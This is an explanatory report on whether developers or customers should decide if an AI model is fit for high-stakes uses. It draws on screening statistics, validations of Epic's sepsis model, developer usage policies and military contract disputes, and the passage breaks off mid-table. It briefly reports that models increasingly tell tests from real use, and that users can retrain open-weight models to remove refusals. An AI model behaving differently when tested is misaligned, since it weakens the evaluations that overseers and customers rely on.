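# Who decides whether an AI model is fit for a high-stakes use: the developer or the customer

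## What it means for a model to be fit for a use

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a brain scan or a question, into an output, such as a warning or an answer. Many organisations use models they did not build. A hospital may buy a program that looks for bleeding in the brain, or a ministry may subscribe to a chatbot, and someone must decide whether the model is good enough for the job. The company that built the model knows how it performed in testing, and the organisation that uses it knows the job. Their disagreements matter most in high-stakes uses, where an error can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty or livelihood.

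### The parties

The *developer* is the organisation that builds a model and supplies it to others, and the *customer* is the organisation that obtains the model and uses it. EU law calls roughly the same roles "provider" and "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the EU's AI Act, defines "provider" to include a firm that commissions a system and sells it under its own name, even if the firm wrote none of the code.

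Other companies often stand between the developer and the customer. An integrator builds someone else's model into its own product, and a reseller passes a product on unchanged. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the AI Act's version of this chain, which runs from the provider of a general model, through the provider of a system with a narrower purpose, to the deployer. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a customer who heavily modifies a general model may also take on a provider's duties under the Act.

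A long supply chain makes it harder for anyone to know what they are relying on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adopts the term "accountability horizon" for how little a company can see beyond the firms it has contracts with. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Some risks arise only from the way two firms' components interact, and may not appear until the customer switches the system on.

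An AI system also affects the people it is used on, such as a patient being scanned, a suspect whose face the software matched, or a claimant whose benefit stopped. *Appendix A*, a list of the roles in AI work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes these people and notes that they may never interact with the system. They are usually not party to any agreement between the developer and the customer, but much of the risk falls on them, whatever that agreement says about who bears it.

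### Why fitness is not a property of the model alone

A system is *fit for purpose* if it does a particular task well enough for what is at stake, in a particular setting and with particular users. A change in any of these can change whether it is fit. A program that reads scans well from one make of scanner may do badly with another. A tool that helps a radiologist who double-checks it may harm patients where a tired junior doctor accepts its output without checking. Engineering standards also tie validation to a particular use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts the international standards body's definition of validation as objective confirmation that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application", which means that nobody can validate a model in general.

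In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that one can ask a meaningful question about safety only after specifying a context. Their main example is phishing. A fraudulent email and a marketing email can have the same text, and the model that writes it cannot see the web page it links to. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some precautions belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about deliberate misuse and allow that their argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents.

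Suppose a screening tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. A specialist clinic uses the tool on patients of whom 20% have the condition, and a public health programme uses the same tool on a population in which 1% do.

| Per 1,000 people screened | Clinic (20% have it) | Programme (1% have it) |
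|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alarms (90% of those people) | 180 | 9 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms (10% of those people) | 80 | 99 |
| All alarms | 260 | 108 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 9 ÷ 108 = 8% |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*, the chance that a person with an alarm has the condition. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the general formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

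positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where *prevalence* is the share of people screened who have the condition. Nothing about the tool differs between the columns. Even its overall accuracy is the same, since it classifies 900 of every 1,000 people correctly in both places. A developer could truthfully advertise "90% accurate" to both customers, and one of them would get eleven false alarms for every correct one. To bring the programme's alarms up to the clinic's 69% without missing more cases, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.6%, or four false alarms per 990 healthy people in place of 99.

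Real products show the same effect. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of programs that look for bleeding in head scans. The commercial programs had a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 95%. The reviewers calculated from those figures that about 61% of alarms would be correct in an ordinary emergency department and about 89% among high-risk trauma patients. The worked example also makes its tool look better by assuming that sensitivity is the same everywhere. In the pooled studies, the commercial programs' sensitivity was about 8% lower, in relative terms, in clinical use than in validation studies.

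A customer can have the right numbers and still misread them. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind, with every figure they needed. On each problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. The average score was negative because confident mistakes outweighed confident right answers. The sample was small and came from two hospitals and one university, but the results agree with decades of earlier work. The problems used percentages, the usual format of product information. Earlier studies found that people do better with counts of people, as in the table above.

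### Measurement, acceptance and permission

Arguments over whether a model is "fit" tend to run together three questions:

- *Measurement*: does the system perform to a given standard here?
- *Acceptance*: is the remaining risk worth taking?
- *Permission*: may the customer use the model this way at all?

How well a model performs in the place where it will be used is a question of evidence. A developer's own tests can estimate performance on the kind of data the developer used, but the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that they cannot show how a model will perform in other hospitals, with other patients or on other equipment. That requires *external validation*, a test on data or in a place that the developer did not use to build the model.

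Measuring a model's risk well does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) discusses how to measure risk but leaves organisations to set their own risk tolerance, which it defines as readiness to bear risk in order to achieve an objective. That definition falls a little short for high-stakes uses, because the organisation that accepts the risk is often not the one that bears it. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternative. A tool that reads scans and misses one case in ten may be worth using if otherwise nobody would look at the scans until morning.

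The phrase "fit for purpose" covers both measurement and acceptance. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, from two US health agencies, defines it in the glossary of its *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) for medical research as a conclusion that the level of validation is "sufficient to support its proposed use". Someone has to judge what is sufficient. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is one way to set out that judgement so that others can inspect it.

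Permission comes from a contract, a statute or a regulator, and it can be granted or refused whatever the test results. Suppose the public health programme in the table runs a trial and confirms that the tool reaches 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on its own population. The tool then passes on measurement. It also passes on acceptance, because the next step after an alarm is a cheap blood test and the programme decides that early treatment justifies eleven false alarms for each correct one. (If the next step were surgery, the programme would probably reject the same figures.) But the developer's licence covers only patients whom a specialist has referred, so the programme does not have permission for this use. Showing that the tool works does not change the licence, and if the developer claims that the use is unsafe, it needs evidence beyond the contract.

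Conversely, a licence can allow a use that nobody has tested. Keeping the questions separate helps in disputes such as the one between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War over contract terms, because a party may have a good claim to answer one question but not another.

### Intended use and the documents around it

The *intended use* is the task, users, subjects and setting for which the developer says the product is meant. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, explains that the amount of evidence a regulator requires for a medical device depends on what the manufacturer claims it can do, and that regulators look for those claims in advertising, websites and social media posts as well as in the formal paperwork. The EU AI Act uses a similar term, "intended purpose", which covers sales material and technical documentation as well as the instructions. The European Commission's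 text of the Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve that purpose, so the developer's wording sets the standard for judging its own product. That wording does not settle everything, because the Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that one could have expected.

*Off-label use* is a doctor's use of a medical product outside the intended use that a regulator cleared. In this report, *out-of-scope use* is the equivalent for other products. Either kind of use may work well, but the developer's evidence did not cover it.

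A *model card* is a short document, published with a model, in which the developer states the intended use, test results and known limitations. Developers fill these in very unevenly. A *system card* is the longer report on safety and testing that a leading AI developer publishes with a new model. Both are mainly about measurement. They can show a customer how the model did in the developer's tests, but this falls far short of showing how it will do on the customer's ward.

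An *acceptable use policy* is the developer's contractual list of forbidden or conditional uses. It sets what customers are permitted to do, and a use's absence from the list does not mean the model has passed any test for that use. A *disclaimer* is a seller's statement that a product does not suit some use, or that the seller accepts no liability for that use. It can warn the customer, but it can also shift the losses from an error onto the customer without making the error less likely. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto users, which weakens it when the users lack practical control over the product.

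### General-purpose models

All of this fits a product with one purpose. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the developer and customer of a task-specific system often build it together, understand its single purpose from the start, and know or can foresee the harm it might do. A *general-purpose model*, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, from drafting a school newsletter to summarising a patient's record, and its developer sells it without one defined task.

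Anyone can put the local prevalence into the formula for the screening tool and calculate the result. A hospital that wants a chatbot to sort emergency patients by urgency may have no sensitivity or specificity to put in, because the developer never tested the model on that task. The developer can offer results on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions, but these are a poor guide to performance in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may do well at a hard task and fail at an easier one. Success at medical examination questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can sort emergency patients. They also reported that models had more often come to distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*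 (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and found that benchmark success was often a poor guide to the results people wanted. One recurring mistake was to treat an easily computed score as a measure of something much harder to define. Another was to treat what people achieve with the AI's help as a lasting gain in their ability. These 28 cases cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that a high benchmark score cannot replace a test on the actual task.

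The knowledge needed to judge fitness is also split between developer and customer. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how customers will use a system, and that a customer may not realise its use carries risks the developer did not consider. Raman and colleagues meet the same difficulty with fairness, because fairness depends on context and the models are designed without a fixed one. They ask developers to disclose whom they supply and to study how design choices affect later results. They ask customers to run their own evaluations, since customers are closer to the people affected. They do not prescribe outcomes. This is a sensible way to divide the work of gathering facts, but it leaves open who then decides whether the model is fit for the use.

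The legal concept of an intended purpose is also hard to apply when the provider had no specific purpose in mind. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, an article in the legal trade press, sets out two readings of the AI Act. Under the first, a developer who merely fails to prevent a high-risk use has not intended it, and most of the responsibility passes to the deployer. Under the second, a developer whose acceptable use policy mentions a high-risk application has acknowledged it as a function of the system. If regulators took the second view, a developer who wrote careful conditions for medical use could have heavier duties than one whose policy didn't mention medicine.

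An integrator can solve part of this problem by choosing a specific task for the model. A firm that builds a general model into a product for sorting emergency patients, for example, can measure performance on that task. But the integrator did not train the model, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that integrators rely on the developer's assurances for much of what they need to know about the model's behaviour.

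## The case for letting the developer decide

The argument for the developer starts from its knowledge of the model and runs roughly like this:

1. The developer has seen the model fail in training and testing.
2. It learns of errors from all its customers, while each customer sees only its own.
3. Harm often falls on people who never agreed to the risk, so the customer's willingness to accept that risk is not enough.
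4. After delivery, the developer may be unable to see a dangerous use or stop it.
5. It should therefore decide before delivery which uses the model is fit for, and refuse the others.

Customers sometimes cannot check what a supplier gives them. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests taken by foreign students in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Home Office, the ministry responsible for visas, lacked the expertise to validate these results and started cancelling visas anyway. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. The case shows how badly a customer can need expert judgement, though it doesn't show that the supplier's judgement was good. Dario Amodei,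 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appealed to a developer's knowledge when he refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) said the models were "simply not reliable enough" for that use.

A developer with many customers can also notice patterns that no single customer could. Anthropic explains in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it drew on a year of observed misuse, including propaganda offices that ran networks of fake accounts. But developers may learn much less about ordinary errors, since a hospital may never discover that a model misjudged a patient, let alone report it. Having many customers helps only if someone collects the results and checks them. Hundreds of hospitals used a program from the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.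 Raji and colleagues note that it took a validation by outside researchers to show that the program's risk estimates were poor in other hospital settings.

The people harmed by an error may have no say in the purchase. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of those accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Russell hadn't accepted this risk just because the state had. But this doesn't mean the developer should decide on his behalf, since the state pays the developer. An outside body could also protect such people, perhaps better.

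The developer also has less influence over how its model is used after delivery. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* points out that a company cannot practically audit how the military uses a model inside classified work. A developer that wants any say over such a use has to settle it before delivery.

These premises better support letting the developer veto a use than letting it approve one. If a developer's tests show that a model often misreads drug doses, a hospital has good reason to worry before it runs any test of its own. Even if the model does well on those tests, the hospital still has to find out whether it reads doses well with local records, drugs and staff.

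### The duty to show that a product works

Raji and colleagues argue that whoever sells a system should first show that it works. They began with a crowdsourced database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- *Impossible tasks*, such as inferring criminality from a face, which no amount of engineering could make work.
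- *Engineering failures*, such as Idaho's formula for limiting disability assistance, whose builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors.
- *Failures after deployment*, such as the higher risk of false matches when Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches.
- *Communication failures*, in which a seller overstates or misrepresents what its product can do.

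A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks, and Raji and colleagues conclude that it has no place on the market. They want adequate assessment, honestly communicated, to be "a minimum requirement for mass deployment".

All 283 cases are failures, so they cannot show how often AI products fail, and they predate today's general-purpose models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applied the same taxonomy to general-purpose AI and added that some failures appear only in real use, so even an informative test may not justify a firm claim that a product works. It is reasonable to expect a seller to show that its chatbot does the jobs it advertises, but not that it does every job a customer might try.

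US sales law already contains a version of this duty. If a seller knows the buyer's particular purpose, and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement, the law implies a warranty that the product is fit for that purpose. Raji and colleagues think AI that does not work would breach this warranty. But the compensation is roughly the value of the sale, which is little use to someone in Russell's position.

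Requiring developers to prove that a product works does not give them the right to decide where others may use it. Raji and colleagues do not want to leave the judgement to sellers, because they consider self-regulation far from adequate due to "clear conflicts of interest".

### From a warning to a refusal to sell

A developer that judges a use unsafe has several ways to act on that judgement. The weaker ones depend on the customer's cooperation.

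A warning is the weakest safeguard, because the customer has to read it and then act on it. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, and got 28 false matches with a database of mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match, at 95% or 99%. The ACLU had used the default setting. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted thresholds of 80% or 85% in its sales material and put the advice to raise them in manuals that users did not read. At least one police customer said it did not know it needed to change the default.

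A contractual condition allows a use but attaches duties to it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) set such conditions for high-stakes uses, and both companies revised them in late 2026.

| | Anthropic, in force from 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, in force from 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | "A qualified person must meaningfully review a High-risk AI Recommendation" | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" |
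| Who reviews | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A human; for tailored advice that requires a licence, a licensed professional |
| Telling the person affected | Required | No general duty |
| Areas | Eleven, including medicine, credit, employment and public benefits | Twelve examples, including medicine, credit, employment and migration |
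| Decisions in policing | Banned | Allowed only with OpenAI's approval and human judgement |

Anthropic adds conditions for equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and limits on speed, dose and the like must not depend on the model's output. The company also makes exceptions, such as letting an insurer pay a claim in full on the model's recommendation without human review, where the law allows.

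Anthropic counts setting triage priority as a high-risk use. A hospital may therefore use Anthropic's model, Claude, to sort emergency patients if a qualified person reviews each recommendation before it takes effect and the patients know that AI was involved. Neither company's condition requires the hospital to measure how often the model sorts patients correctly. These are rules about permission, so a hospital could comply with them while using a model that sorts patients badly.

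The conditions rely on the human reviewer to catch the errors. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security partnerships that reviewers may defer to a system, lack the time to assess its output or be unable to understand it. In Idaho, officials who heard appeals against the assistance formula believed they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result.

A contractual ban removes the need to judge the quality of review. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to decide, or even recommend, whom the police should arrest or what sentence a court should pass. It monitors use and can limit, suspend or end a customer's access, so it can enforce the ban to some extent where it can see what the customer is doing. Some of its bans are negotiable, because it may tailor restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI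 will consider police uses that Anthropic rules out. The two companies sell broadly similar models, so this difference probably comes more from their policies than from what either has learned in testing.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and add filters that block outputs as the model produces them. These safeguards work even if the customer hasn't read the contract. But, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing emails, the model usually receives only the request, so it cannot detect whether a doctor will check its advice. A filter strict enough to stop an attacker will also stop some legitimate researchers. Anthropic lets customers in cyber security and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

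The strongest measure a developer can take is to withhold a model from one customer or from everyone. This prevents the use of that model, but it also denies the customer any safe uses and ends whatever influence the developer had over how the customer works.

### How far to trust the developer's judgement

Developers earn money by saying that their products work. Raji and colleagues cite IBM, which promoted its Watson system as a remedy for a wide range of healthcare problems. The MD Anderson cancer centre cancelled its Watson contracts after a $62 million project had no results to show. A developer can also protect itself with disclaimers. Anthropic warns customers that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases", which is true of any product and doesn't help a hospital decide whether to use one for triage. A company that combines broad advertising with broad disclaimers can collect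 the revenue and leave the customer with much of the risk.

The law gives developers some reason to back their disclaimers with real restrictions. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* warns companies that admitting a weakness in a system card can later become evidence that they knew of the danger. A developer that documents a risk and then does nothing about it risks a claim for failure to warn. However, this may also tempt developers to document less.

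Another reply is that outsiders can scrutinise the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These evaluations may make the company's general safety claims more believable, but they don't assess whether a model can sort emergency patients.

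The profit motive makes a developer more credible when it turns down a sale because its product would fail. The developer is giving up money, so its judgement deserves more weight than its assurance that the product will succeed. A disclaimer attached to a completed sale lacks this credibility because it costs the seller nothing.

Developers also know little about the customer's setting. They can ask about it, as OpenAI does when a customer wants an exception to its rules, reviewing the customer, the proposed use and the safeguards. OpenAI used to review far more widely. According to its record of policy changes, customers building applications had to wait for its approval until October 2022 and had to register their applications until November 2022. OpenAI then turned to monitoring for violations. Individual review probably becomes unworkable once a developer has a great many customers,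 and general rules take its place.

General rules fit particular settings badly, and the developer can change them. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced extra safety measures for uses that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance, because these have serious consequences and need specialised expertise. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* limited these measures to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses. The 2026 version applies them to anyone who uses the products for a high-risk recommendation. A customer may therefore face new duties even though its own service has not changed.

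### Whether a refusal is legitimate, and whether it works

When the customer is a public body, a developer's veto can look like a private company making government policy. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objecting to leaving the US military's rules "in the hands of one private company". OpenAI largely agrees with the principle. It describes itself as "not elected" and argues that accountable democratic institutions should settle how governments use AI, although it still lists uses it will not support.

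The natural reply is that a developer who refuses to sell to the state isn't governing it, since the state can buy elsewhere or build its own system. The strength of this reply depends on the buyer's size. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that US agencies often order through a master agreement negotiated by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. If that agreement includes the vendor's acceptable use policy, an individual agency generally cannot override it. The agency could negotiate its own contract, but the process would be burdensome.

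The Pentagon, by contrast, is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its contract terms can become de facto rules for the industry, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). Lawfare reports that a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. The memo also called for models free of usage-policy constraints on lawful military applications. That wording is broad enough to cover safeguards inside the models as well as contract terms.

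The developer has the strongest claim to a veto when it says the model will fail at the job, because officials can examine that factual claim. If the model works but the developer objects to what a lawful government wants to do with it, knowing the model well gives the developer no special authority. The developer may still refuse as a matter of conscience, but that argument doesn't depend on its knowledge of the model.

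A developer's refusal may also achieve little if a competitor takes the work. When Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find targets and produce other battlefield intelligence, Palantir took over its contract. Just Security reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to let the military use its model in classified settings without restrictions. It proposed that developers refuse collectively, since there are few leading models and their developers would have considerable leverage if they all held to the same limits. They did not do so, and Toh and Mullins report that other AI companies made deals that appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models.

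Replacing a supplier can still be slow, which gives others time to examine the reasons for the refusal. In October 2026, Toh and Mullins found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. Customers can also learn from the refusal. If one developer has good evidence that current models cannot do a job reliably, a customer should want to know why a competitor's model would do better.

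Most of the controls fail for an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the trained numerical values so that others can run the model themselves. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that such developers often cannot detect a harmful use, let alone remedy it. Only about a fifth of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have use policies, and these may not bind anyone. A user may never have agreed to them, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Many developers also release models under standard open-source licences, whose broad permissions conflict with any limit on use. A custom licence can include the restrictions, but the developer still has to find violations and pursue them. Users can also retrain the model to remove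 its refusals.

This makes the decision before release more important, but it also changes what the developer is deciding. The developer can warn users or withhold the weights, but it cannot release them to a clinic that will test the model carefully while keeping them from one that won't.

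## The case for letting the customer decide

The case for letting the customer decide rests on the customer's knowledge and accountability. A clinic that tests a model on its own patients learns something the developer could not have told it, and the clinic has to answer for what happens to those patients. Public bodies can also argue that the law makes the decision theirs.

Whether a system is fit for use depends on many things an outsider cannot see. A hospital knows which patients it treats, how many nurses work at night, and what staff do when an alarm sounds and the specialist is busy. These things also change. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, sepsis alerts surged across 24 US hospitals. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the researcher Karandeep Singh said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. A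 developer may know how often its program raises an alarm in testing, but not which hospital staff will be free to respond.

The customer also knows what it would do without the tool. A hospital with a dedicated sepsis team loses little by rejecting a mediocre tool, while a hospital without such a team may benefit from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context supports the customer up to a point. In AI as Normal Technology, they suggest that people treat safety as a property of the model partly because it would be convenient if a company were liable only when its model fell short of a guarantee. Once context matters, they write, responsibility becomes "extremely messy". They want third parties to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer that finds a danger it cannot fix is better off not having looked. They do not conclude that customers should decide.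 They also leave over-reliance on medical and legal advice outside their argument, and accept that studying the model itself makes sense there. If a model gets drug doses wrong everywhere, a hospital's knowledge of its own wards won't make the model fit to use. Context gives a customer good reason to reject a model that passed the developer's tests, but much less reason to use one that failed them.

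The argument from accountability is that whoever is held responsible for the result should make the choice. US health agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, whichever company supplied the software. Doctors, who answer for their patients, may use a medical device off-label. A ministry, unlike a supplier, answers to courts and voters, and the Pentagon appeals to this kind of mandate when it demands "any lawful use" of AI models. But a customer can have the authority to use a system that doesn't work. Michigan had the authority to pursue unemployment fraud, but its detection system was inaccurate. Accountability also doesn't encourage careful testing unless someone can trace the harm back to the software. When a program misses a case of sepsis, the patient's decline may look like the ordinary course of the disease.

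### What one hospital found when it tested

Epic's sepsis program provides the best evidence that customers need to run their own tests. The first version, released in 2018, gave each patient a score for the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared those scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, and published the results as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The hospital's alarm went off at a score of 6 or higher. The published figures give these counts:

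| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program detected 843 of the 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83%, and 12% of its alarms were correct. It classified about 80% of stays correctly, whereas a program that never raised an alarm would have classified 93% correctly.

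The researchers' main measure was the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Epic disputed what this showed. It told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers had left out the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic also said that Michigan had used a low threshold, which suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ordinary ward staff, and that hospital administrators could see the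 full formula and the accuracy figures.

The point about the threshold is weak. A hospital committee had chosen 6, which is within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the program already caught only a third of cases and would have caught even fewer. Changing the threshold would not affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

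Epic had a better reply about the program's purpose. It told TechTarget that doctors recognise many septic patients by themselves, and that the model would probably have picked out 183 whom they might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same 183 patients, who had not received antibiotics in time, as evidence that the program added little. There was one such patient for every 38 with an alarm. The hospital is best placed to judge whether this is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how long each check takes and what else the nurses would be doing.

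### Which patients count as having sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. According to Singh, one of the researchers, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. His team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use. He still said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides differed over the definition.

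Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing mattered. They examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the AUC at three cut-off points:

- With every score up to discharge, it was 0.87.
- With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- With only the scores from before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss.

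Some decline was likely, because an earlier cut-off leaves the model less data. But the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Its predictions probably reflected what doctors already suspected. Despite its AUC of 0.87, the model would have given almost no help to a hospital that wanted a warning before its doctors suspected sepsis.

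Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition" (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). For the second version of its sepsis model, it adopted an international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. The hospital group Mass General Brigham then ran that version on 198,494 patient visits, without showing clinicians the scores, before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which counted 5,832 of the visits as sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition for reporting hospital quality to the government, which counted 2,366, and 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, which counted 3,881. The developer has to pick one definition when it trains a model, but only the customer can tell whether that definition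 matches what the customer needs to know.

### The same program in different hospitals

Definitions do not explain all the variation. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University tested the first version on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the results for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. At the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12% of patients had it, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the best results, where the rate was below 5%, it was 0.72.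 Between these extremes, the AUC was only loosely related to the sepsis rate, so a hospital could not have worked out its own result from its rate.

Epic's published figures were sometimes right. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of another Epic program, which predicts when a patient will deteriorate, and got an AUC of 0.79 against Epic's 0.80. For a program that estimates the need for end-of-life care, they got 0.76 against Epic's 0.89. A hospital reading Epic's figures would have had trouble telling which to trust. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate locally.

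The second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records, is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had retrained it. It beat the first version at all of them, and its results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The differences between sites remained large:

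| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than of Oregon's, because fewer of its patients had sepsis.

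The study also shows how much a customer still depends on the developer. Epic had found in its tests that scores were unreliable in the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and it advised hospitals to discard them. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. A hospital that didn't know about this limitation could have trusted scores that Epic already knew were unreliable.

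Neither of these evaluations could show whether the program saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to measure deaths, and at Mass General Brigham nobody acted on the scores. A local test of accuracy does not prove that patients benefit.

### Customers who do not test

The main objection to letting customers decide is that many never find out how a model performs on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from their electronic records supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients.

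A year later, the picture was somewhat better. The US government's health technology office, ONC, compared the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the same survey:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
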